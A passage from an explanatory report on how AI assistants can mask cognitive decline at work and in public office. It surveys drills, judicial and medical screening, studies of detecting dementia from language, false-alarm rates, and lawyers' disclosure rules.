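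A general duty to disclose a diagnosis would also miss many of the people it was meant to identify, because they have not been diagnosed. People often first see a doctor years after the first signs, and some would wait even longer if seeing one meant having to tell their employer. Meanwhile, Anita would have to reveal a condition that may make no difference to her work.

There is a good case for a narrower duty that would require Colin and every other controller to report any safety task they can no longer do without help. The duty would apply whatever the reason, including failing eyesight or exhaustion from a new baby, and no one would have to name a diagnosis. But people with cognitive decline do not always notice it, so the plant cannot rely on self-reporting alone.

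### Testing the work instead

An employer can learn much of what it needs to know by looking at how people work with their tools. This also works better in hiring than relying on letters or take-home assignments, which AI can write. An employer could give applicants an hour of realistic work with the assistant they would use in the job, and talk to them about what they did. Applicants with disabilities should be able to use their own aids if the employer can accommodate them.

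**Testing the person and the tool together** is the fairest check for most jobs. The Second Circuit held that if an aide was a reasonable accommodation for Borkowski, the school had to provide one before judging her by unannounced observation. The school could then continue its surprise visits. Anita's employer could likewise look at a sample of her invoices and ask how she handled the unusual ones. It should do this on several days, since her abilities may vary and the assistant may not adjust. For Colin, this test would mostly repeat the reassuring monthly reviews.

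**Checking what happens when the tool fails** would find the difference those reviews miss. The plant could run simulator drills in which the assistant is silent or gives bad advice. In ten drills with bad advice, the fit controller in the example would notice the problem about nine times and the impaired controller about once. Everyone in the control room should take part, and they should know that drills will happen but not when. A drill that measures how well someone handles an alarm is probably not a medical examination under the EEOC's definition, which covers tests that seek information about a person's health.

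The same drill would be unfair to Anita. The Second Circuit said that an employer's evaluations must measure job-related skills and not the disability itself. Testing whether she can remember forty invoice numbers without her assistant would measure her memory, which the job no longer depends on. Her employer needs a plan for outages, such as a colleague who can make urgent payments.

**Asking about tools instead of diagnoses** is cheaper. A manager could ask the whole team which tasks they use an assistant for and what they would do if it stopped working. Most people who use AI at work have no cognitive impairment, so the question is unlikely to reveal a disability, though asking one person why they need so much help might. The answers would show which jobs need a backup, but they would provide little evidence of whether a particular person understands the work. Some workers might also stop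 using a helpful tool to avoid reporting it, as the people Dixon and colleagues interviewed did when they feared exposure.

If Colin does badly in several drills, the plant has the objective evidence it needs to ask about his health. It should first check for simpler explanations, such as poor training or a confusing screen. It can then go through the demands of the job with him, as *Potential of the Job Demands and Accommodation Planning Tool* (Bak, Kokorelias and colleagues, 2025) proposes for workers with mild cognitive impairment or dementia. For each demand, it can look for support that fits. The Alzheimer's Association's *Cognitive impairment in the workplace* also recommends reviewing accommodations over time and asking whether the person wants to stay or retire.

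The ADA would not require the plant to have a colleague make all of Colin's shutdown decisions, because that would remove an essential function of his job. But the plant might have a vacancy for someone to train new controllers and write procedures. Colin's thirty years of experience would be useful in that role, and he could keep using the AI assistant.

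## Judges, doctors and elected officials

A chemical plant can run drills for everyone in its control room. Few people can test a judge, a senior surgeon or a president this way, although their mistakes can harm many others. People in these roles also have staff who write much of what goes out in their names, so a good document was weak evidence of their abilities long before AI. Nobody seems to have documented an AI assistant hiding incapacity in any of these roles. The evidence comes from cases involving human helpers, and from judges and doctors whose work involved AI but whose capacity nobody doubted.

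### Law clerks and ageing judges

US federal judges hold office for life. Their median age reached 70 for the first time in 2023, and a tenth of them are 85 or older, according to Maryland Today. Their law clerks, usually recent graduates, research the cases and often draft the opinions in which judges explain their decisions.

Black, Owens and Wohlfarth (2024), in *Cognitive Aging, Law Clerks, and Party Briefs*, tested whether judges rely more on this help as they age. They analysed over 370,000 opinions by about 2,430 judges. One measure tracks function words, such as "the", "of" and "which", because writers tend to use these at steady rates whatever the subject. The rates should vary more across a judge's opinions if a changing group of clerks writes them than if the judge writes them all.

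Suppose two judges both use "which" ten times per thousand words on average. In four opinions, the first judge uses it 9, 10, 11 and 10 times, and the second uses it 4, 16, 7 and 13 times. The average squared distance from ten is 0.5 for the first judge and 22.5 for the second, so the second judge's opinions look more like the work of several people.

Black and colleagues found that this kind of variability rose significantly with age. They also found that older judges' opinions resembled the briefs (the written arguments each side submits) more closely and copied more of them word for word. Older judges took longer to finish their opinions, according to Florida State University's *In New Book, Professor Ryan Owens Explores the Impact of Cognitive Aging*.

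These patterns are consistent with judges delegating more work because thinking has become harder. But a judge might also delegate more after learning which clerks to trust, or to have more free time. Judges of any age may copy from a brief because it states the law well, and a judge can decide a case carefully and leave all the writing to a clerk. The findings describe a tendency across thousands of opinions, so they cannot show that a particular 82-year-old judge has stopped deciding cases.

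AI could make the function-word measure misleading. A judge who replaced four clerks' drafts with one assistant's would probably sign more uniform opinions, and researchers could take the lower variability as a sign that the judge was writing more of them personally. An assistant can also reword a brief so thoroughly that few matching phrases remain to show that the judge relied on it. Researchers who repeated the study in ten years might therefore conclude that older judges relied on help less, even if they relied on it more.

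Clerks sometimes do more than draft. A former clerk on the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeal court, recalled in Above the Law (2011) that one very old judge's clerk negotiated with other judges over the outcomes of cases. That clerk once emailed the judge's vote on rehearing a case from her personal account, writing in the first person. This is one person's recollection from years later. The judge may well have told her how to vote, but the other judges could not have known that from the email.

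Judges' staff now also use AI. In letters that Senator Charles Grassley released in October 2025, the federal trial judges Julien Neals and Henry Wingate explained how rulings full of errors had been issued in their names. An intern working for Neals had used ChatGPT, and a clerk working for Wingate had used Perplexity, another AI tool. Both courts published drafts that had not gone through the usual checks, and lawyers in the cases noticed because the drafts contained obvious mistakes. Nobody suggested that either judge lacked capacity, but the letters show that AI-written text can become a court's ruling before the judge has properly reviewed it.

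### Judge Newman and the tests she refused

Pauline Newman, 99, is a judge on the Federal Circuit, an appeals court that handles patent cases, among others. Since 2023 her colleagues have been trying to find out whether she is still fit to hear cases. The dispute shows what an overseeing institution can do when a member refuses to be tested, though it does not involve AI.

The Judicial Council of the Federal Circuit's *In re Complaint No. 23-90015* (2025) cites sworn statements from more than a dozen employees who described confusion, memory loss and apparent paranoia in Newman. The council thought her own emails showed the same problems. One IT staff member had noticed her forgetting basic tasks that used to be routine. Newman dismissed the statements as "petty grievances" and later blamed a new sign-on system for her trouble with computers. The council replied that the staff had described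 a decline that began long before the new system.

A committee of judges ordered Newman to take neuropsychological tests, which last a day and measure memory and thinking in detail. She refused. The council suspended her from hearing cases for a year, then renewed the suspension in 2024 and 2025. It has found her guilty of misconduct for refusing to cooperate, but has not found that she is disabled.

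Newman says that the three doctors she chose as experts all examined her and found no disability. One relied partly on a scan of blood flow in her brain. Other experts said doctors do not normally use such scans to assess cognitive impairment, and the doctor who did the scan accepted that it could not rule out every form of dementia. Another of her experts had advised her to take the tests. Newman (2025) pointed out in her response to the council that none of its experts had said she was disabled either.

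She also argued that the council should decide the question on the evidence it already had. The council answered that it could not certify a disability without the tests. A certificate would allow the president to appoint an additional judge to the court.

In March 2026 the Judicial Conference Committee on Judicial Conduct and Disability, a national committee of judges, upheld Newman's latest suspension. In its decision, *In re Complaint No. 23-90015* (2026), the committee expressed no view on whether she can do her job. The Supreme Court declined to hear her case in June. In August, Chief Justice John Roberts transferred the matter to the Atlanta-based Eleventh Circuit (Perez, *Oldest federal judge, 99, gets new shot*, 2026). The public learned of the transfer only in October. According to Law360's *Uncertainty Surrounds Judge Newman's 11th Circ. Transfer*, the move offers the neutral evaluation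 she had long wanted, but lawyers are concerned about how transparent it will be.

The complaint against Newman should have been transferred to a neutral council much earlier. Fix the Court's *The 28 Times (And Counting) a Judicial Misconduct Complaint Has Been Transferred* (2024) argues that a judge's closest colleagues should not decide whether that judge has committed misconduct. The council's members had worked with Newman for years, and a neutral council might have persuaded her to cooperate, but the council thought a transfer was unnecessary while the only question was whether to order tests.

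If an inquiry ended when a judge refused testing, any impaired judge could block it, but counting refusal as proof of impairment would bar a healthy judge who refused because she distrusted the people ordering the tests from hearing cases. Treating refusal as separate misconduct avoids both results, yet three suspensions have left Newman and the litigants without an answer about her fitness.

An AI assistant could have prevented some of the evidence that started the case. It could have rewritten Newman's emails and explained the computer system to her every morning without the IT department knowing. Employees who spoke to her in person would still have had concerns to report.

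Even if she took the tests, they would not show how well she works with the help every judge gets from clerks. A fair next step would be to let her prepare a case with her usual help and then discuss it alone with judges from another court. They could change a fact and ask whether it affected the outcome, as Ruth's assessor did. Age would be a poor substitute for such an assessment. In *Aging Judges*, Shen (2020) opposes forced retirement because individual brains age differently.

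### Screening older doctors

Nearly a quarter of practising American doctors are over 65. Some hospitals now require doctors from a set age, commonly 70, to be screened when they apply to renew their right to treat patients there. The screening covers the cognitive and physical abilities that matter for clinical work. A worrying result normally leads to fuller testing and a review of the doctor's performance. If these confirm a problem, the hospital may lighten the doctor's schedule, move them to teaching or end their clinical work.

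Yale New Haven Hospital has published some of the few figures on how many doctors are identified by programmes that test older clinicians. In 2020 two of its physicians, Leo Cooney and Thomas Balcezak, reported that the hospital had tested 141 clinicians aged 70 or over and that 18 of them (12.7%) had cognitive deficits likely to impair their ability to practise independently. These results come from one hospital, so they cannot give a national rate, and they do not show that any of the 18 had harmed anyone.

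The case for screening everyone above a certain age is that colleagues often don't report impairment. Catherine DesRoches and colleagues surveyed 1,891 American doctors and reported in 2010 that 17% had direct personal knowledge of an impaired or incompetent colleague in the previous three years. A third of those doctors had not reported the colleague, most commonly because they believed somebody else was dealing with it. Others expected that nothing would happen or feared retaliation. The survey covered addiction and plain incompetence as well as cognitive decline. It also counted only doctors who had noticed a problem, and fewer would notice one in a colleague who used an AI assistant.

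Doctors object that the age limit is arbitrary, that the tests are imperfect and that a wrong result could end a career. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission sued the Yale hospital in 2020, alleging age and disability discrimination. The worry about wrong results is reasonable. Suppose 100 of 1,000 older doctors are impaired, and a screening test flags 85 of them along with 90 of the 900 who are not. More than half of the 175 flagged doctors would be fit to practise.

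A false alarm does less damage if the hospital confirms results before acting and lets doctors challenge them. Written policies often omit these safeguards. Of 29 health care organisations' policies, fewer than a quarter described an appeals process, a right to legal representation, or the standard for restricting a doctor's work. The organisations' general staff rules may contain some of these protections, though few doctors are likely to know that. Medical leaders also said they wanted to offer adjustments that would keep older doctors in practice, but few could give an example.

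Fairness also depends on the comparison group. A 72-year-old doctor can score well for their age and still have lost abilities the work requires, so hospitals should compare older doctors with healthy doctors who perform well. Younger doctors can also be unfit to practise, and an age-based programme never tests them, so hospitals should not hold older doctors to a higher standard.

AI assistance can hide a doctor's cognitive decline more easily in patient notes than in a supervised screening test. A doctor who takes the test online at home could ask an assistant for the answers.

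### Colonoscopies with the AI switched off

AI can hide a loss of skill even in healthy doctors. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious areas on the screen as the doctor looks.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021. After that, the software switched on automatically on some days and was off on others. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the introduction with 648 done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors who performed them had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

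Before the software arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of these patients. Afterwards the figure was 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

Results from the days with AI could not have shown this drop, because they combine the doctor's skill with the software's. Across 20 earlier randomised trials, AI raised detection by an average of 8.1 percentage points. If the software added that much to the lower Polish rate, doctors using it would find adenomas in about 30.5% of patients. A hospital that looked only at results with AI would see an improvement on the original 28.4%, even though its doctors had become worse at finding adenomas by themselves.

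Different patients or seasonal changes could explain some of the drop. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, points out that the comparison was not randomised and covered only three months on each side in one country. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower detection, but more of them were men, which would raise it. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex.

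A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors before they used AI, while they used it and after it was taken away. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 mm, a convenient stand-in for adenoma detection.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
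|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors improved while they had the software. For both groups, the difference between the phases before and after AI could have been chance once the researchers had allowed for factors such as patients' ages. Among the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were 7% lower after AI than before, with a confidence interval from 24% lower to 12% higher. A small loss of skill is possible, but the Polish estimate of 31% lower odds falls outside that range.

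The two studies used different software and different measures. The Polish doctors also switched between days with and without AI, whereas the Norwegians stopped using it altogether. Perhaps the Polish doctors had begun to expect a prompt and looked less carefully on days without AI. Neither study establishes this, and the two together don't show how often AI weakens doctors' skills.

The Polish arrangement is still a good model for checking how well doctors work without AI. The software went off on a schedule, so nobody had to single out older doctors or ask doctors about their own diagnoses. A hospital could do the same for a few days each year, as long as working without AI remained an accepted standard of care. The hospital would need many procedures per doctor before drawing conclusions, because a doctor whose true detection rate is 28% could find adenomas in about 15% to 41% of 50 patients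 by chance alone.

### Who approved the president's decisions?

Elected officials have no employer who can screen them for incapacity at 70 or turn off their AI assistant for a day. In the United States, the vice president and a majority of the cabinet can declare a president unable to serve, but the president chose them. One argument about President Joe Biden's last years in office concerned who had approved the documents that carried his signature.

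In October 2025 the Republican majority on the House Oversight Committee published a report on Biden's aides and their use of an autopen, a machine that reproduces a signature. The majority alleged that the aides had hidden a decline in his health and that records did not properly show his approval of many official acts. It considered acts void without such proof and asked the Justice Department to investigate.

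The committee's Democratic minority said the inquiry had found no evidence that anyone had used the autopen without Biden's authority or made decisions in his place. The minority cited testimony from White House officials that he had carried out his duties and authorised the acts in question. Biden has said he made the decisions himself, including clemency decisions that he gave orally.

The Justice Department advised in 2005 that a president may sign a bill by directing someone else to attach the signature, including by machine. The legal question is whether the president gave that direction. A signature cannot show this, whether a machine or an aide produced it, and a gap in the records does not prove that he gave no direction.

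An office can avoid disputes over whether an official authorised a decision by making a record at the time. The record would include who presented the choice, the official's decision in their own words, and who heard it. At least one witness should be from outside the official's inner circle. Such a record proves that the official authorised the decision but not that they understood it, since a president could say "yes, do it" in front of three witnesses without having followed the briefing.

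AI assistants make the witness more important. An assistant can draft an order, summarise it in two lines, ask for approval and log the reply. If the official taps "approve" on whatever appears, the log will be complete and accurate, but nobody will have heard the official discuss the decision. If the assistant can also approve things on the official's behalf, its log proves about as much as the Ninth Circuit clerk's email.

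In September 2025 the House of Representatives announced that it would make Microsoft's Copilot, an AI assistant that can draft and summarise documents, available to as many as 6,000 staff. Staff already wrote members' letters, so AI drafting does little to reduce the letters' value as evidence of a member's capacity. A member using an assistant alone is a bigger change, because no aide would be there to notice a problem.

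### What each check would find

Suppose a judge, a surgeon and a senator have each lost the ability to weigh new information, and each has an excellent AI assistant.

| Check | What it could reveal | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Live questioning without a device | Whether they can explain a decision and respond to a new fact | Problems that come and go, or that practised phrases cover for an hour |
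| Peer review of files | Whether the finished work is sound | Who did the thinking |
| Reports from close colleagues | Confusion in conversation, repeated questions, changes in behaviour | Anything colleagues do not see or choose not to report |
| Cognitive tests from a set age | Weak memory or attention without help | Impaired people below that age, and how well someone works with help |
| Work with the assistant switched off | Whether the skill is still there | Whether the job requires that skill without help |
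| Records of authorisation | Who approved an act, and when | Whether that person understood it |

AI assistants weaken peer review the most, because it mostly checks documents. Live questioning is the least affected, and two of the three jobs already include some. Appeal judges question lawyers in open court and discuss cases with the other judges on the panel. The panel could agree to hold those discussions without devices or prepared notes. A hospital would have to arrange something similar for its surgeons, such as asking each one to talk through a recent case and then changing the details.

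Everyone in the role should be asked the questions, as with litigants and control-room staff. Disabled people should be able to answer with their usual aids, and the law on accommodation at work supports this where it applies.

A senator's mental capacity is harder to check than a judge's or a doctor's. The Constitution sets requirements of age, citizenship and residence for senators but none of mental capacity, and a compulsory test would give whoever ran it power over the voters' choice. Voters can watch how candidates handle unscripted questions, but quickness and charm on television also affect how candidates come across. A candidate who speaks slowly after a stroke may understand a bill better than a fluent rival, so interviewers should allow more time and judge the content of the answers. If a candidate refuses all unscripted interviews, voters have little to go on except speeches and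 letters that another person or an AI may have written.

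## Whether an assistant can recognise incapacity

The charity trustee's colleagues see only her finished emails, but her AI assistant also receives the muddled drafts. A duty to report doubts about her capacity would make sense only if the assistant could reliably detect signs of incapacity. Researchers have tried for over a decade to detect dementia from language. Their software detects it fairly well from short clinical tasks, but they have rarely tested it on months of ordinary messages, and having dementia is not the same as lacking capacity.

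### Detecting dementia in a picture description

In the most common task, people describe a drawing of a kitchen. A boy stealing cookies is about to fall off a stool, and the sink is overflowing because his mother has left the tap running.

People with dementia tend to use a smaller vocabulary. One measure of this divides the number of different words by the total number of words. "The boy is on the stool and the stool is tipping" has seven different words out of eleven, a ratio of 0.64. The ratio falls as texts get longer, so researchers have to compare texts of similar length. People with dementia also tend to refer to things vaguely, as in "he's giving it to her" when they have not said who or what they mean. They repeat themselves more and pause more often or for longer.

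A classifier is a program that sorts people into groups using measurements like these. Researchers train it on descriptions from people whose diagnosis they already know, and it learns how much weight to give each measurement. It then calculates each new person's probability of dementia and flags those above a chosen cut-off. A lower cut-off finds more people with dementia but also flags more people without it.

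A language model can also score the signs directly. In *AI-based Cognitive-linguistic Features for Dementia Assessment in Picture Description*, Xu, Kadambi and colleagues (2026) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, rate transcripts from 0 (normal) to 3 (severe) on seven features and quote the passages that supported each rating. For unclear use of pronouns, healthy speakers averaged 0.37 and people with cognitive impairment averaged 1.27. A classifier that used these ratings correctly classified about 85% of 48 test descriptions.

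### Where the figure of 83% comes from

*Forgotten Words* (Floresca, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports that software using only a person's words reaches an average accuracy of 83% across 51 studies, citing *A Systematic Review of Natural Language Processing Techniques for Early Detection* (Shankar, Bundele and Mukhopadhyay, 2025). The review covers 51 studies, but in its results section the average for words alone is 85.5% and comes from only six of them, with an average of 228 participants. The 83% figure appears in its abstract.

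These were also studies of speech. Shankar and colleagues excluded research based on medical records or other text, so the figure provides little evidence about typed messages. Of the 51 studies, 21 used picture descriptions and eight used conversations with chatbots or other virtual agents. Fewer than ten followed people over time. *A Systematic Review of NLP for Dementia* (Peled-Cohen and Reichart, 2025), a broader review of over 240 papers, found that half dealt only with detecting dementia from clinical data.

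Accuracy can also look better than it is if the groups differ in other ways. In Xu and colleagues' main collection, the patients were on average seven years older than the healthy speakers and had nearly two years less schooling. Xu and colleagues corrected for these differences when comparing the two groups' ratings. Without such a correction, a classifier might partly be detecting age or education.

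### How people and language models judge the same words

*Dementia Through Different Eyes* (Peled-Cohen, Zadok et al., 2025) compared 27 people with no expertise in dementia with three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro). The people and models read transcripts of the kitchen description, 514 in all, and judged whether each speaker was healthy or had dementia, which here included mild cognitive impairment. Ten people and all three models judged each transcript, and the researchers took the majority vote of each group.

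The people correctly flagged 57% of the 283 descriptions from speakers with a diagnosis, and the models flagged 60%. The paper's breakdown of the errors implies that the models wrongly flagged about a fifth of the descriptions from healthy speakers, and the people more than a quarter. The people also misread some cues, such as short sentences, which they took as a sign of health even though speakers with a diagnosis used them more often.

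The models relied heavily on visible slips such as hesitation and grammatical mistakes. In the 88 cases where they disagreed with both the people and the diagnosis, they always answered "healthy" if such slips were absent. Spellcheckers and dictation software can remove many of these slips before a message reaches an assistant.

Newer models may do better, but they may also err in a different direction. The review *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Health Research and Care* describes an earlier test in which Bard, a former Google chatbot, labelled about 60% of healthy speakers as having Alzheimer's disease. An update could therefore make an assistant more likely to judge a user impaired even if the user had not changed.

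### Evidence from everyday use

The study closest to daily life, *Cog-TiPRO* (Qi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), included only 15 older adults. It collected the commands they gave Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, at home over 18 months, about 47 per person each week. Eight had scores on the Montreal Cognitive Assessment that suggested mild cognitive impairment. Signs of impairment included making the same request three or more times within 30 seconds, saying "that thing" in place of a missing word, and starting to correct an alarm time, then going back to the wrong one.

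The best system was right about 73.8% of the time, or for roughly 11 of the 15 people. Calling everyone impaired would have been right for eight. Qi and colleagues tried many systems on the same few people, so the best one would probably do worse on new people. Without the sound of the voice, its accuracy fell to 64.4%, which is discouraging for assistants that receive only text.

Typed conversations gave a similarly weak result. In *Conversational AI for Perceived Cognitive Decline Screening in Older Adults* (Gautam, Sargent and colleagues, 2026), a chatbot interviewed 153 adults aged 55 or over about their lives. Software then predicted from the transcripts which of them had earlier reported experiencing cognitive decline. The best method was right for 23 of the 31 people in the test group, but answering "no" every time would have been right for 20.

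The way people type may reveal more about their capacity than the finished text does. *Passively collected smartphone behaviour as a reliable and feasible measure* (Keijzer, van Liere and colleagues, 2025) recorded the phone typing of 40 people for 28 days. People with lower scores on the Mini-Mental State Examination left longer gaps between characters (a correlation of -0.71) and took longer to resume after deleting something. Only ten of them had dementia. An assistant would not have these timings unless its app recorded every keystroke.

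### What months of conversation could add

An assistant may be able to compare a person's current behaviour with their past behaviour, which an institution can't do from one clear letter. Ruth, the widow selling her house, might ask who the buyer is on four mornings in a row. Her conversations might also show that she used to correct her requests and question the drafts, but now does neither. The assistant can notice these changes only if the app keeps the conversations and gives it access to them. Otherwise, it knows little more about her than a stranger would.

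Most of these changes have innocent explanations too:

| Change in the conversations | Another explanation |
|---|---|
| The same question several times in a day | Two people share the account, or the first answer was unclear |
| A smaller vocabulary | The user has switched to a second language |
| Vaguer messages in the evening | The user is tired or has started a new medicine |
| No more corrections | The user has learned that the assistant copes with typing errors |
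| Odd words in the middle of a sentence | Dictation software misheard them |

People can also repeat themselves because software mishears them, especially if their speech is unusual. *Interacting with Alexa* (2026) followed an adult with Down syndrome who used the device at home for nine months. Alexa worked less well with non-standard speech, but the user had to retry less often as effective ways of communicating with it emerged. Repeated requests may therefore reflect poor speech recognition rather than poor memory.

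Language matters as well. A classifier that Floresca and colleagues trained on English transcripts scored 0.455 on Filipino translations of such transcripts, where chance would score about 0.5. They avoided machine translation because it tends to turn halting speech into fluent sentences. Dictation can have a similar effect. Xu and colleagues found that automatic transcripts narrowed the gap between patients and healthy speakers in how well they picked out the important parts of a picture, from 0.97 points to 0.83. Typing speed has its own confounds, since most timing measures also differ between healthy people and people with multiple sclerosis, according to *Digital remote monitoring of people with multiple sclerosis*.

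### Why most flags would be wrong

In the example of screening older doctors, just over half of the flags were wrong, and that share rises when the condition is rarer. A test's sensitivity is the share of people with dementia it flags, and its specificity is the share of people without dementia it does not flag.

Suppose an assistant has 10,000 users, 2% of them have dementia, and the test's sensitivity and specificity are both 83%. These figures are assumptions, and 83% is probably too high for ordinary chat. The test would flag 166 of the 200 users with dementia and 1,666 of the 9,800 without it. Only 166 of the 1,832 flags, or about 9%, would be correct.

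| Users with dementia | Sensitivity | Specificity | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 83% | 83% | 166 | 1,666 | 9% |
| 10% | 83% | 83% | 830 | 1,530 | 35% |
| 2% | 88% | 96% | 176 | 392 | 31% |

The second row might describe an app for older people. The third uses the median results from *Natural language processing of electronic health records for early detection* (2025), Shankar and colleagues' review of software for detecting cognitive impairment from clinical notes. That task is easier than an assistant's, because a clinician may already have written down a concern.

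If 2% of users have dementia, a test with 83% sensitivity would need a specificity above 98.3% for most of its flags to be correct. Even at that specificity, a test run every month would wrongly flag about 19% of healthy users within a year if its errors were independent from month to month. In practice, the errors would probably recur in the same people, so the test would wrongly flag fewer users but would flag each of them more often.

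Software that screened recordings of real medical appointments for cognitive impairment also made many errors. Psychiatric News' *Assessing Cognitive Status With Acoustics* (2026) reports that it analysed the sound of 179 patients' conversations with their doctors, missed 32% of the impaired patients and wrongly flagged 36% of the others. More than a fifth of the patients in the study were impaired, and about 30% of the software's flags were correct. The researchers calculated that 16% would be correct in a clinic where a tenth of patients were impaired.

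Psychiatric News reports an overall accuracy of around 73% for the software, but those error rates imply an accuracy between 64% and 68%. EMJ's *Primary Care May Reveal Cognitive Impairment* reports the 73% as a different measure, the chance that the software ranks a randomly chosen impaired patient above a randomly chosen unimpaired one.

A weak flag still gives some information. In the first row of the table, it raises the chance of dementia from 2% to 9%. That might justify offering the person a simpler explanation, but it would be a poor reason to write to their employer.

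### From dementia to a particular decision

Even a correct flag would not show incapacity. In the survey by Rogers and colleagues, people with mild cognitive impairment or early dementia read about the study and gave their own consent before answering, and some later took part in discussions of about 80 minutes. If, for illustration, half the correctly flagged users could still make the decision in question, fewer than 5 in 100 flags would identify someone whose dementia prevented them from making it.

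A dementia test would also miss many people who lack capacity for other reasons, such as psychosis, a brain injury or confusion caused by an infection. It would probably not have flagged SJ's vocabulary, for example, because the problem was what she believed about her diabetes.

The content of a conversation is better evidence than its style. Suppose the assistant has explained the sale to Ruth, and she replies, "If I don't like the flat I'll just go back home." Her reply is fluent, but it shows that she has misunderstood the main consequence of selling. A classifier gives each person one score for dementia, whereas this reply is evidence of whether she understands the decision she is making. However, she may only need a clearer explanation.

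### Screening people without telling them

People who ask for help with a letter have not agreed to a medical test. Of the 35 people in the study by Qi and colleagues, only 15 agreed to daily collection of their voice commands at home, though some of the others may have had reasons besides privacy. A user who does not know they are being tested also cannot correct a mistaken result, for example by explaining that a grandson wrote the odd messages.

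The errors would probably most affect people who write in a second language, have had less schooling or have a speech impairment. Peled-Cohen and colleagues warn that suspicion of dementia can damage trust, cause stigma and lead to unjustified limits on a person's autonomy. Users who feared this might hide their difficulties from the assistant, just as some of the workers with cognitive decline hid theirs by giving up helpful tools.

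Supporters of silent screening can reply that some people live alone and have nobody else to notice a decline. Early detection can also lead to treatment, or reveal that a medicine is causing the decline. But the US Preventive Services Task Force has found too little evidence to recommend screening all older adults for dementia, even when doctors do it openly.

Live Science's *Can AI detect cognitive decline better than a doctor?* describes a system, not yet in clinical use, that would work in the background, reading notes from routine appointments and explaining any concern it raised. A doctor could then examine the patient. A chatbot company usually has no doctor to do this, and its users did not come to it for medical care.

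Making monitoring opt-in would address much of the privacy objection. Someone who has just received a diagnosis might welcome it, but people who deny that anything is wrong would probably leave it off, so monitoring would miss some of those who most need help.

### Checking understanding without a diagnosis

An assistant can check whether someone understands a decision without having to detect dementia. Before sending Ruth's acceptance of the £400,000 offer, it could ask, "Where will you live once the sale goes through?" An open question like this is more useful than "Are you sure?" because almost anyone can answer yes to that. If her answer is wrong, the assistant can explain the sale again in simpler words.

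The assistant could avoid singling anyone out by asking this of every user who is about to take a serious step that is hard to reverse. Gautam and colleagues' results give some support for asking directly, since questionnaires, cognitive tasks and personality measures predicted perceived decline better than chatbot interviews. That comparison is partly circular, because several of the questionnaires also asked people about their own decline.

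These questions can annoy users, who may copy the answer from the assistant's last message. They could also become a barrier. Meng and colleagues found that protective features helped people with severe impairment but could restrict those with mild impairment. They cite "dignity of risk", the idea that people with cognitive disabilities should be able to make choices and take reasonable risks.

If Ruth gives one wrong answer, the assistant should therefore explain again, without blocking the sale. If she still expects to go back to her old house after three plain explanations on different days, the assistant has a specific reason to doubt that she understands this sale. It can tell her why, and she can correct it if the mistake was in its explanation.

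## What an assistant should disclose, and to whom

If Ruth still misunderstands the sale after three explanations, her assistant could, besides telling her so, stop helping with the sale or inform her son, her solicitor or the buyer. Lawyers, brokers and other human helpers have long faced the same choice. Their rules are a useful guide, although nobody wrote them for software.

### What a lawyer may reveal

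American states largely base their rules for lawyers on the American Bar Association's Model Rules. Rule 1.6 (reproduced by the IADC, an association of defence lawyers) forbids lawyers from revealing information about a client's case unless the client gives informed consent, the work implies permission, or a listed exception applies.

In February 2026 the American Bar Association replaced Rule 1.14, which deals with clients who have trouble making decisions, citing changes in science, the law and its practice (*2026 Midyear Meeting Daily Journal*, 2026). Stanley's *Proposed Amendments to Michigan Rule of Professional Conduct 1.14 and Its Comments* (2026), which proposes that Michigan adopt the new rule, includes its full text. The rule covers clients who have substantial difficulty understanding or evaluating information, or making or communicating decisions, "even with appropriate support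 or accommodations". It therefore does not cover a client who decides well once an AI assistant has explained the papers.

Under Rule 1.14, a lawyer may take protective action for a client with these limitations only if the client also risks substantial harm and cannot adequately deal with that risk. The lawyer may then reveal as much as seems reasonably necessary to protect the client's interests, but the rule does not permit disclosure to protect other people. If the charity trustee's own lawyer realised that she did not understand the sale of the building, the lawyer could warn the board under this rule only to protect her, perhaps because the charity might sue her, and not to protect the families who use the hall.

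According to the official comments, the lawyer should consider what the client can do, not only a diagnosis, and whether more help would solve the problem. Possible next steps include waiting to see whether things improve, talking to the family, and contacting a doctor or an adult protective agency. Before consulting anyone, the lawyer should find out whether that person is likely to act against the client. The lawyer must tell the client about any protective action.

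Stanley argues that the old rule pushed lawyers towards guardianship by naming it as an example of protective action, but a legal ethics blog post, *ABA approves amendments to Model Rule 1.14* (2026), considers the analysis essentially the same as before. The model rule binds nobody until a state adopts it, and several states were considering it in June, according to Bloomberg Government's *ABA, State Bars Urging Attorneys to Pivot From Guardianships* (2026).

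Rule 3.3 adds a duty of candour to the court. A lawyer may not knowingly make a false statement to a judge. A lawyer who has offered important evidence and then learns that it is false must correct it, even if that means revealing something confidential. The rule does not generally require lawyers to volunteer doubts about a client's understanding. In criminal cases, according to the new comments to Rule 1.14, courts disagree about whether a defence lawyer may, or must, raise such doubts without the client's consent. So a lawyer can often keep quiet about a client's confusion, but cannot tell the judge that the client wrote every word alone if the lawyer knows otherwise.

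### A phone number given in advance

American brokers have the name of a person the customer has agreed in advance they may call, which lawyers usually lack. FINRA's *4512. Customer Account Information*, a rule from the body that regulates US brokerage firms, requires firms to make reasonable efforts to get the name of an adult "trusted contact" for each personal account. The firm must tell the customer in writing that it may speak to this person about possible exploitation, the customer's contact details or health, or who holds a power of attorney. Customers can still open an account without naming anyone.

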